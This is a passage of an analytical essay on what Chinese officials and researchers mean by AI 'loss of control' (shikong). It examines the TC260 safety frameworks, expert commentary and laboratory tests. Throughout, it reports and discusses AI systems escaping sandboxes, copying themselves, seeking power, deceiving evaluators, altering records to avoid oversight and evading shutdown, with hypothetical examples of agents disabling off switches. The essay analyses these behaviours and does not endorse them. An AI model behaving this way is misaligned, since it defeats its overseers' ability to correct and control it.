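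Human control may also mean more than the ability to stop a machine. Arcesati cites an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech. If the essay is representative, she writes, the Party may be leaning towards an idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. That idea would cover what English writers call passive loss of control.

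The political use is easier to see when the thing to be controlled is text. Framework 2.0 recommends filtering the inputs and outputs of AI models to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". This wording could cover blocking either bomb-making instructions or answers on a banned political subject. A chatbot that discusses the banned subject is not controllable in this sense, even if it obeys its user and stops when told to. A censor might well call the resulting online discussion shikong, though the chatbot itself would not be out of control.

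In cybersecurity, a hidden weakness can keep a system from being kekong. For example, a bank's servers might contain a backdoor that its staff don't know about. The servers could run normally for years, and nobody would call them shikong. The bank would lose control of them only when an intruder used the backdoor to take over.

The set phrase zizhu kekong (自主可控), which English texts often translate as "independent and controllable", expresses the preference for domestic technology. "Independent" here refers to China's independence from foreigners. A hospital that runs foreign software on foreign chips lacks zizhu kekong even if every machine does exactly what the staff want, because a foreign supplier or government could cut off updates. A system made entirely in China could be zizhu kekong and still break down or evade its operators.

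Zizhu can also mean "autonomous". Framework 2.0 uses it this way in its escape scenario, where the fear is that a future AI will obtain outside resources by itself (自主获取外部资源). In the supply-chain phrase, zizhu is a quality that Chinese planners want for their industry. A translator who didn't know that set phrase could easily turn a sentence about buying Chinese chips into one about autonomous AI.

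Writers also apply kekong to risks, where it means little more than "manageable". Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, proposes safety rules for AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly "From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance", 2025). One aim of the rules is to keep AI risks kekong in normal conditions (常态可控). A risk can be manageable in this sense even if systems fail every week, as long as the failures are small and someone deals with them.

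"Controllable" has so many uses that an official's call for "controllable" AI is weak evidence of worry about shikong in the sense of AI escaping human control. The evidence is stronger when the same passage also mentions shikong or human control, as the principle in Framework 2.0 does.

### Breakdown of norms, disorder and misuse

Three related words cover dangers that English texts sometimes include under "loss of control". Shifan (失范) means a breakdown of norms, often ethical ones. Shixu (失序) means disorder, literally a loss of order. Both begin with the same character as shikong, shi (失). Lanyong (滥用) means misuse or abuse, and its first character suggests excess.

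A single face-swapping app could involve all of these. If pupils use it to humiliate a classmate, that is lanyong. If this becomes so common that nobody finds it shameful any more, that is shifan. If a faked clip of a local official sets off a riot, the result is shixu. If the app keeps producing clips after its operators try to shut it down, that is shikong.

Chinese lists of AI risks often keep these dangers apart. Xi's January sentence listed technological loss of control, ethical lapses and misuse of data as separate items. The draft paper *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the technology company Alibaba, says that AI brings challenges of ethics, order and safety (伦理、秩序、安全). Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* for the state newspaper China Daily, reports that Framework 2.0 also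 has a separate item on challenges to the traditional social order, which it links to changing views of employment, childbirth and education. Since Chinese authors have other words for social disorder, there is some reason not to read that sense into shikong where a text gives no sign of it, although the grammar would allow it.

The line between shikong and lanyong is less firm. In his July speech, Xi called for measures against lanyong and eyong (恶用), "malicious use", and for AI to remain under human control, all in one sentence, according to HK01's Chinese text. Unlike eyong, lanyong doesn't require bad intentions. A school that has software mark every essay might be engaging in lanyong even if it means no harm. Framework 2.0 goes further and treats preventing lanyong as part of the response to shikong. Under a heading about building consensus on AI shikong risks, it calls for tighter control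 over the end uses of AI, including uses connected with weapons, to prevent lanyong, so not everything under that heading concerns runaway machines.

### One word, several English versions

Framework 2.0 was published in Chinese and English at the same time, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. The English version is therefore official, and its inconsistencies didn't come from foreign translators. The table shows the English translations of shikong and one related phrase in passages that Tsinghua CISS quotes.

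| Chinese in Framework 2.0 | Word for word | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 防范失控 | guard against shikong | "prevent loss of control" |
| 失控风险 | shikong risks | "uncontrolled risks" |
| 人工智能失控风险 | AI shikong risks | "loss-of-control AI risks" |
| 人工智能失控事件 | AI shikong incidents | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 技术失控风险 | technical shikong risks | "risk of loss of control" |
| 知识、能力失控 | shikong of knowledge and capabilities | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" |
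| 脱离人类控制 | breaking away from human control | "loss of human control" |

The same phrase, shikong fengxian (失控风险), is translated as both "uncontrolled risks" and "loss-of-control AI risks", which mean different things. An uncontrolled risk is one that nobody has managed, such as an unfenced cliff, while a loss-of-control risk is the possibility that control will fail. "Uncontrolled risks" comes from the passage about threats to human survival, where an English-speaking specialist would most expect the technical term. In Jiang's article, a law professor commenting on the same principle warns of "runaway risks", a third version.

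"Incidents where AI loses control" has a different problem. It makes the AI the one that loses control, like the man with the bad temper, so an English reader could reasonably think the AI had been controlling something. The Chinese almost certainly means that the AI is out of control.

As the last row shows, neither the heading of the escape scenario in Framework 2.0 nor the description below it contains the word shikong. The Chinese heading instead uses tuoli (脱离, "break away") to state explicitly that AI escapes human control, and the English heading uses "loss of human control". Searching the Chinese text for shikong or the English text for "loss of control" would therefore find the weapons passage but miss this heading, which is the clearest description of escape.

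Official translations of the formula with kekong also vary. HK01's text of Xi's July speech has anquan, kekao, kekong (安全、可靠、可控), which Framework 2.0 translates as "safe, reliable, and controllable". In the official English text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), Xi wants AI to be "safe, secure and controllable". The English sentence has no equivalent for kekao ("reliable"), which of the three words most clearly concerns malfunction.

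## AI systems that escape human control: the Chinese version

In September 2024, Framework 1.0 warned in one sentence that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This is close to what Western safety researchers mean by loss of control. Framework 2.0 repeated the scenario in a stronger form a year later. The scenario is the best evidence that official Chinese worries about losing control of AI include AI escaping human control.

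How closely the Chinese and Western meanings of "loss of control" match depends on what else the drafters use the term to cover, and on whether they think an AI system must become self-aware before it can escape human control.

### A takeover among the ethical risks

The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. It places AI escaping human control among the risks of use, as the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

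This is an odd category for a machine takeover, and the choice affected the remedies, because the drafters pair each group of risks with countermeasures. For ethical risks, they propose that developers filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and that AI systems in key sectors have efficient emergency controls. Emergency controls might stop a misbehaving system at a power company, but neither measure would do much about an AI that had already copied itself to rented servers abroad. The drafters make a more relevant proposal elsewhere in the document. They want developers to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, though they don't give a figure.

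The English heading of the scenario is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere, in a passage on AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and transport. It has the malfunction sense there, since it appears beside "system performance degradation" and "interruption", and its causes are improper use and outside attacks.

The English version also words the risk slightly more strongly than press accounts of the Chinese do. It says "there is a risk" of AI doing these things, whereas according to The Straits Times, the drafters' point was that such a future could not be ruled out. That is a weaker claim, because an official who can't rule something out may still think it very unlikely.

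### What Framework 2.0 added

TC260 led the work on Framework 1.0 and gathered comments from across the AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For Framework 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The drafters thanked contributors including Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and the technical organisations closest to the government, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

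Because the document has so many authors, it is good evidence of what Chinese specialists could agree to publish under a regulator's supervision. It is weaker evidence of how much any of them worries about AI escaping human control, which is one of nearly 30 risks it covers. Sheehan and Singer say it is unclear how the Party ranks these risks, though they expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the top priority.

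The one change to the scenario is that AI might now undergo a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources and copies itself. If capabilities rise gradually, regulators can tighten the rules as warning signs appear. After a leap, the first clear sign might be a system that people can no longer control, so safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

Framework 2.0 adds a class of "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Jiang reports that the escape scenario has moved to this class, which also includes falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. (The text of Framework 1.0 has only two classes of risk, and SESEC lists the third as new, although Geopolitechs describes 1.0 as if it already included it.) Framework 2.0 also makes preventing loss of control one of its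 governing principles, so the scenario is no longer only an entry in a list of risks.

An appendix on trustworthy AI makes the principle more specific. It says AI systems should have a human control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer note that this comes first in the appendix. For extreme situations, the appendix suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control".

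These measures work at different moments. Suppose a brokerage has an AI agent that trades shares. Under final decision authority, a person must approve any large trade the agent proposes. A circuit breaker automatically stops the agent once its losses pass a limit. One-click control lets a supervisor who sees something wrong stop everything immediately. Final decision authority is also relevant to passive loss of control, because a person who approves trades without reading them has that authority in name only.

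The controls in Framework 2.0 are better suited to preventing an escape than to ending one, because they all depend on the system running where its operator can reach it. A switch at the brokerage can't stop a copy on someone else's computer. The same problem arises with open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release for anyone to download and modify. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, including that criminals could more easily train malicious ones. But they find its remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, unsatisfying.

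Framework 2.0 also has a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Assessors are to consider how people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. Intelligence matters for escape, though it may matter less for other harms. A simple program that sets train ticket prices won't outwit the people who try to switch it off, but it can still do a lot of damage across a whole country.

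### Weapons knowledge as *shikong*

Framework 2.0 also uses shikong for "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", a risk that does not involve an AI system escaping human control. According to the drafters' explanation in Jiang's article, developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and some models can also look up further material. Extremists or terrorists could use these models to learn how to design and make the weapons, which would undermine "existing control regimes".

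That last phrase probably explains the choice of word. Governments already use treaties, export lists and secrecy to try to control who learns to make a nerve agent. A chatbot that gives a recipe to anyone who asks would weaken this control, even though it obeys every user. In the proliferation sense, then, loss of control means that the people who were supposed to guard the knowledge no longer control who gets it.

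A year earlier, Framework 1.0 described nearly the same danger without the phrase "loss of control". It listed the danger under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" (those with both civilian and military purposes), warning that AI greatly reduces the skill that non-experts need to make and use such weapons. The 2025 version relabelled this misuse risk as a loss of control. Part of the increase in mentions of "loss of control" between the two versions therefore comes from the new label, and isn't evidence that Beijing had become more worried about rogue machines.

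The table sorts the uses of shikong that Tsinghua CISS quotes from Framework 2.0 by what is out of control.

| What is out of control | Chinese phrase | Likely sense |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 防范失控 (guard against shikong), 失控风险 (shikong risks) | Escape, because the principle mentions human survival and human control |
| AI | 人工智能失控风险 (AI shikong risks), 人工智能失控事件 (AI shikong incidents) | Escape or malfunction, with measures against misuse under the same heading |
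| Technology | 技术失控风险 (technical shikong risks) | Unclear from the phrase alone |
| Knowledge and capabilities | 知识、能力失控 (shikong of knowledge and capabilities) | Proliferation |

Escape and proliferation are different problems that call for different remedies. To limit proliferation, Framework 1.0 recommends keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data and better tracing what people use AI systems for. Neither step would stop a capable model from copying itself, which takes computer skills rather than knowledge of chemistry. A circuit breaker can stop a model that behaves strangely, but it can't stop a terrorist from using weapon instructions the model has already provided.

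Some measures would help with both dangers. Keeping a powerful model on the developer's own well-guarded servers would make theft and escape harder. Testing before release could reveal either danger, though a test of whether a model provides bomb recipes would not detect self-replication.

### How Chinese experts read the frameworks

Chinese commentators have treated the new principle as a serious change. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He thought the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. But in the commentary, published on the CAC's website, he also described the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A Western specialist on AI escape would probably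 mention only the last of these. Wang doesn't seem to find the combination strange, and it makes sense from the state's point of view, since a system nobody can control would threaten all three.

Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives the reading closest to Western discussions of extinction. Jiang quotes him on the need to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. In another commentary, which Sheehan and Singer translate, he says Framework 2.0 brings existential risks into policy, and his examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. Hong groups the dangers by how bad the outcome could be, which puts the proliferation and escape senses together even though the AI does what its user asks only in the first.

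Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, is one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance. In an interview with People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning" of the three (translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through*, 2026). Under this division, a terrorist getting a recipe from a chatbot is misuse and mass unemployment is a systemic effect, so neither counts as loss of control.

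Xue also warns that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself without further help from human engineers, and that nobody would then know how capable it could become. English-speaking researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is one of their main reasons for expecting that control could fail quickly. Xue thinks people must avoid reaching that stage and keep ultimate control of AI systems.

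Xue's remark that misuse and losing control "have already begun to emerge" fits less well, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require. He may have been thinking of the escaped OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that same month. Or he may be using "losing control" more broadly. His three risks closely match the report's three groups, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, except that he lists "losing control" instead of malfunctions. If he means all malfunctions, the term includes chatbots inventing facts, which already happens. He doesn't define the term in the interview, so either explanation is possible.

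Shikong has a smaller role in a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) describe shikong and misuse as things that go wrong when people use AI as a tool. They expect this view to fail with superintelligence, which they see as a new kind of agent with first-person experience, self-awareness and an understanding of how to preserve itself. Superintelligence, the most alarming system in the report, therefore falls outside what they call shikong.

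Yang and colleagues draw instead on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who held that people always live within shared spaces, from a couple to a nation, and are formed by them. They expect AI to create such spaces too, and to change the people inside them. Their example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. The chatbot was still under the company's control, but an off switch would have helped only if someone had known to use it.

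For superintelligence, Yang and colleagues propose an ethical "contract" between humans and machines. Software would monitor for conflicts between the two, suspend any disputed action and leave the final decision to people, as Framework 2.0 does. But the proposal assumes that a superintelligence would comply with the suspension, which many Western researchers doubt. Yang and colleagues are philosophers rather than regulators, and their report mainly shows that Chinese authors can worry about superintelligence without making shikong their central term.

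### Joint statements and laboratory tests

Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists allow a cleaner comparison, because the same people signed both the Chinese and English texts. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should act to gain undue power. Others cover help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and systems that mislead their designers or regulators.

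Self-replication and the pursuit of power both appeared in Framework 1.0 six months later. That doesn't prove that the drafters took them from the scientists, because both ideas had been common in the field for years. The official scenario also mentions self-awareness, which isn't among the scientists' red lines, and leaves out deception, which is. An inspector can try to catch a machine that deceives its testers, but it's much less clear how an inspector would recognise a self-aware one.

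The group's July 2025 statement from Shanghai called for both the alignment and the human control of advanced AI systems. The signatories thus distinguished the aims that developers give a system from people's power to correct it. The official frameworks cover the power to correct a system much more than they cover its aims.

Chinese and Western ideas of loss of control are most alike in laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the most active Chinese organisations in AI safety research, according to logogram, and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line that equal progress would form on a graph.

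The laboratory wrote a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. As summarised by Yang and colleagues, who credit it to Concordia, the framework has developers identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate each model against them, and then reduce and manage the risks they find. The thresholds are a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which a model must not cross. The framework's four kinds of risk are misuse, shikong, accidents and systemic risk.

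Putting accidents in a separate category removes most of the ambiguity found in the official texts. A hospital program that misreads a scan is an accident, and a patient who asks a chatbot for poison recipes is misusing it. Shikong then refers only to a system escaping its overseers' control, so at least in this document, a translator can write "loss of control" without misleading a specialist.

In a July 2025 technical report, the laboratory and its partners tested leading models for abilities including self-replication, strategic deception and unsupervised AI research. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line on self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, crossed it. A British or American testing team would recognise both the questions and the way the results were reported.

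Those results are now old. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model from reaching other systems. Escaping one is far less serious than a takeover, but the Shanghai tests were meant to detect this kind of behaviour early.

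### Does the machine have to wake up?

Self-awareness is the item that fits worst with Western accounts, which usually attribute loss of control to misalignment. A misaligned system resists correction because correction would stop it from reaching its goal, and it can do this without any feelings about its own existence. For example, an agent assigned to keep a website online might disable the only account that can shut the agent down, because a shutdown would take the website offline.

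The official scenario doesn't mention goals. Where a Western writer would probably explain why the system would seek power, the drafters list "developing self-awareness". One could therefore read the scenario as a different theory, in which a machine becomes self-aware and then begins to act for itself. The order of the list is weak evidence against this reading, because the AI acquires resources and copies itself before it becomes self-aware, but the drafters may not have intended any order.

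If officials believed that only a self-aware machine could escape human control, they could dismiss every incident in which a model was only trying to get a high score. They might also fund research on machine consciousness instead of the better password controls they needed.

Chinese scientists have used words such as "consciousness" loosely. In 2021, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and six colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of human-level AI that listed the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one of three sources of danger. According to logogram, in some passages "consciousness" seems to mean a general ability to learn from few examples. In others, it seems to cover what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness (a model knowing what it is and whether it is being tested) and scheming (a model hiding its aims). If the frameworks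 use "self-awareness" in this way, much of the difference between Chinese and Western discussions disappears, because a model can notice that it's being tested without being conscious.

Zhang Bo, by contrast, has speculated that fully aligning a language model with human values would require giving it self-awareness, which implies that self-awareness might make a machine safer. He also sees an inherent tension between intelligence and control, because machines can become intelligent only if people allow them some freedom and initiative. On this account, control might fail even if a machine never becomes self-aware and its developers specify its goals correctly.

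Yang and colleagues come closest to offering a real alternative to the Western explanation, because they include first-person experience in their definition of superintelligence. But they also list mismatched goals among the risks of human-level AI, along with expanding autonomy and people losing skills. They seem to use the Western explanation for the nearer danger of human-level AI and a different one for the more distant danger of superintelligence.

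By 2026, the most practical Chinese writing described loss of control without assuming that AI was self-aware. Hu Naying (2026) discusses the year's incidents in *AI越界警示* ("A warning about AI overstepping"), written for a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua. She is a deputy director of safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Companies had reported that models left their assigned tasks during tests, entered real systems, used false identities and altered records to avoid oversight. Her institute repeated such tests and found that some leading models attacked real systems without authorisation under certain conditions.

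Hu concludes that these incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control (普遍失控), let alone self-aware. She adds that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm but doesn't prove human-like intent. Her explanation is close to misalignment. She argues that if developers reward a model too much for finishing tasks and too little for how it finishes them, it may look for loopholes and may not stop even when it recognises a risk.

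She therefore recommends that operators give each agent only the access it needs and monitor it independently. Telling a model not to use the internet or exceed its authority, she writes, is no substitute for cutting the connection and limiting its permissions. Engineers in London or San Francisco who don't trust their own models recommend much the same.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, also moves in this direction. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development by learning and improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed human foresight and control. The Chinese word for "control" here is zhangkong (掌控), roughly "mastery" or "grasp". The framework keeps the principle of preventing shikong and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

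Framework 3.0 also divides escape into smaller, more testable behaviors. Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI *shikong*: how China and the US can cooperate"), reports that the framework covers models that acquire resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and break out of isolation. Testers can look for each of these without deciding whether a machine has an inner life. The earlier scenario did not include deception.

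Zheng puts the word shikong in quotation marks in his headline. He distinguishes the observed fact that a model broke out of a test from the judgement of how likely this is in ordinary use, and from the policy choice of whether to pause development. Someone can therefore accept that the breakout happened and still reject a pause. Zheng thinks isolated cases under test conditions cannot prove that AI is wholly out of control or justify stopping all research.

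These texts suggest that self-awareness was never a settled Chinese theory of how control fails. It appeared in the most dramatic official sentence, and may have come from science fiction, philosophy or a loose use of the word. Technical writers explaining actual incidents discussed goals, permissions and oversight instead.

### Borrowed words and domestic readers

A sceptic could still doubt that Chinese officials mean what the frameworks say. The scenario in the frameworks resembles Western writing so closely that the drafters may have copied it to reassure foreigners, who had been asking whether China took AI safety seriously.

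There is some evidence for this view. As Sheehan and Singer point out, the drafters tied Framework 1.0 to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI, and issued both versions with official English translations. State media also use "loss of control" in disputes with Washington. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Global Times responded that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to Channel NewsAsia's version of the Straits Times article. The newspaper was using the phrase as much to argue against export controls as to warn about AI.

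Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that Framework 2.0 was written mainly for readers in China. Its publishers launched it during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and would have offered a much larger foreign audience. At the UN, China instead presented a plan for spreading the use of AI. The frameworks have also led to work on technical standards within China. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

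This is good evidence that Chinese ministries and companies are the intended readers, but weaker evidence that they care about escape. The standards TC260 had completed by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which help against fraud and rumours but not against a model that copies itself. The framework could be a real plan for domestic regulation even if its most dramatic scenario was included only for show.

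Later policy makes that less likely. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Developers must become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. "Operational" loss of control may well include ordinary faults, but in September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside.

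Chinese scientists also raised the subject without prompting from foreign diplomats. As early as 2015, Huang Tiejun wrote in Chinese about a "superbrain" that could surpass human intelligence and keep improving itself. He was mostly hopeful and looked forward to humanity merging into something greater, but he admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". The ideas had certainly travelled between countries, and his article ends with a quotation from Alan Turing, but an idea's foreign origin is weak evidence about whether the people who repeat it believe it.

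The fear may also have a domestic form that Western researchers don't share. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's worries as AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". A system that escaped all human control would also escape the Party's, so the Party shares everyone else's interest in preventing that. Their interests diverge if a system stays under the control of people whom the Party does not control, such as a foreign company or a group of dissidents. An official in Beijing could consider that a loss of control, but an American researcher would not, because the system is doing what its users want.

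Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse has worked for years to bring the two sides together and may be inclined to see agreement, but the scientists' statements and the Shanghai tests support him. The article quoting him describes Chinese policymakers as generally seeing AI as powerful, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Someone can believe that AI might escape control and still trust a competent state to prevent it. Many Western researchers who use the same words have much less confidence in their governments.

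That confidence also affects what officials are willing to give up. Framework 3.0 is no more binding than the earlier versions. In an interview with CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to and that companies may follow to win customers' trust. The framework still lists promoting AI innovation as its first priority, a page after it raises the question of whether AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control.

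## Malfunction, accident and unreliable behaviour

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it should but isn't working against its overseers. One way to tell a malfunction from an escape is to see what happens when somebody tries to correct the system. If a hospital pump delivers the wrong dose, a nurse can press the stop button. If the button is broken too, the pump still hasn't escaped, because it did nothing to break the button. In an escape, the system itself defeats the correction, for example by disabling the button or copying itself to a machine that the button doesn't control.

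The amount of harm doesn't show whether a system has malfunctioned or escaped. A faulty pump can kill several patients, whereas an agent that copies itself to another server and then sits idle has hurt nobody. An official who uses shikong for malfunctions may therefore have more deaths in mind than one who uses it for escapes.

### Why misaligned behaviour is a border case

A misaligned system can pursue the wrong goal without resisting anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology counts "goal misgeneralization" among its seven indicators of loss of control. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Its behaviour looks right in training but fails or does harm in a new situation. For example, a cleaning robot trained in offices with grey bins may learn to empty anything grey, and then tip out a grey box of files in its next office. The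 robot stops when told to, so this is a malfunction.

Suppose the robot also learns that people interrupt it when they see it near the box, and starts waiting until they have gone home. It now evades correction, although its goal is the same as before and it has only learned more about what gets in its way.

Engineers' categories often include both cases. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from the American network equipment maker Cisco, sorts the failures of AI agents into three groups. An agent with "excessive agency" goes beyond its authority, perhaps by skipping an approval. In "goal drift", it adds unauthorised work, swaps its goal for another or weakens its own stop conditions over a long session. In "reward hacking", it tries to appear successful, for example by working around a check on its work. An agent that skips an approval may have lost track of the instruction or found that approvals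 slowed it down, and the operator's records could look the same in either case.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that applies the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, also discusses reward hacking and the unsafe reuse of tools under "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour changes for the worse. The report found that safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against such changes. It names two broad dangers, "adversarial exploitation" and "out-of-control risks", so the second seems to cover most of what can go wrong without an attacker.

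### "Behavioural loss of control"

The 2025 white paper on AI agent safety, from which Li took "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), also groups misaligned behaviour with plain faults. The definition applies whether or not the agent resists correction.

The paper lists three causes: poor resource management, drift, and a mismatch in the agent's objective function, the score that the agent is designed to maximise. Only the mismatch has much to do with misalignment. All three could occur in a factory controller no more intelligent than a thermostat.

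The English version of the white paper makes the mismatch sound closer to Western safety research than the Chinese does. It uses "misalignment" for shipei (失配), which Chinese engineers also use for mismatched electrical components. The usual Chinese word for aligning AI with human values is duiqi (对齐), which appears in Framework 2.0. A Chinese reader might well think of a badly tuned machine, while an English reader would think of one that has its own aims.

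The definition also requires physical consequences, which is odd for AI agents, since many only handle files and messages. An agent that wipes a company's accounts would meet the definition only if lost data counts as a physical consequence. The drafters were probably thinking of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment.

Some Chinese researchers study malfunctions without including AI escape in the same classification. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk analysis and response strategies for large language models"), examined 523 cases from 2021 to 2024. In 268 of them, an outsider deliberately attacked or exploited a model. They call the risks in the other 255 "endogenous" (内生) because the model produced the problem by itself. These risks are invented facts, bias, answers that overstate what the model knows, and leaks of private information. None of the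 28 types of risk in their classification is an AI escaping control.

They grade each risk by scoring five factors from 1 to 9. Impact is 0.6D + 0.4A, where D is the score for potential damage and A is the score for the number of affected users. Probability is 0.4R + 0.4E + 0.2Di, where the scores reflect how easily someone can reproduce the problem (R), exploit or trigger it (E) and discover it (Di).

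The worked example is a search engine's chatbot that answered 500 questions about 50 common prescription drugs. Experts judged that 22% of its answers could cause serious harm or death. Damage and affected users both score 9, so the impact is 9. The other factors score 7, 8 and 6, which gives a probability of 7.2. Impact and probability are both in the top band (above 7), so the chatbot gets the highest grade, "high risk".

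Jia and colleagues include no higher grade in their scale because, they argue, today's language models run in controlled environments and behave predictably enough to manage. They consider catastrophic risks beyond ordinary regulation and leave them to specialists, so the absence of escape from the scale is poor evidence that they think it harmless. Their argument about predictability and control was easier to make about cases that ended in 2024 than after the incidents of 2026.

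### An AI "Chernobyl"

In a 2025 paper, Weng, the doctoral student at the Central Party School, connects ordinary faults to the worst case by warning of an AI "Chernobyl accident" (切尔诺贝利事故). The comparison suggests a malfunction, since the Chernobyl reactor had no aims and didn't resist its operators.

Most of Weng's examples also fit the malfunction sense. Some are sudden and hard to foresee, such as a driverless car that misreads a road sign or a medical system that makes a fatal error nobody can trace. Others, such as racial bias in face recognition, build up visibly while companies find reasons to tolerate them. According to Weng, the sudden ones are so dangerous because automated decisions are often irreversible. A car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to correct a false sensor reading. Small errors can also set off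 larger ones, as when trading algorithms cause a market crash.

"Irreversible" here describes an action. Nobody can undo the crash, but someone can still switch off the car. Western scientists who warn of an "irreversible loss of human control" apply the word to the loss of control itself, meaning that nobody could switch the system off.

In Weng's worst case, AI does break through human control, and values, science and technology, and social order all collapse. He wants planners to treat such extreme scenarios as certain to happen, however unlikely they seem. He also writes that the worst case often comes from everyday risks building up, which puts a misread road sign and an AI takeover at opposite ends of the same scale.

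Many Western researchers would object that a takeover differs from a misread road sign in kind, not just in severity. A car doesn't become harder to switch off as its vision gets worse. Weng's scale makes more sense when applied to operators, who will probably ignore the first signs of a serious fault if they are used to ignoring small ones.

His remedies also address both malfunction and escape. He proposes that cities keep a basic offline system that can supply water and power if the advanced one fails, which is a sensible precaution against malfunctions. He also wants critical systems to have a physical cut-off that doesn't depend on their software, which could help with either danger as long as the system is still on the premises. Two other proposals only make sense against something close to escape. One is that AI should have a built-in rule that "loss of control means self-destruction"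 (失控即自毁). The other is that if one region detects an extreme risk, authorities should be able to freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide, although no government has the power to order this.

In his review of earlier research, Weng, a Party School author, uses jishu shikong (技术失控), the phrase Xi used the following January, for several different risks. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that AI might improve itself faster than people can control it, AI researchers' work on a cleaning robot with badly specified goals, and a Chinese legal scholar's fear that foreign systems such as ChatGPT could spread ideology and infringe China's digital sovereignty. These correspond roughly to the escape, malfunction and disorder senses.

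### Invented facts and refused shutdowns

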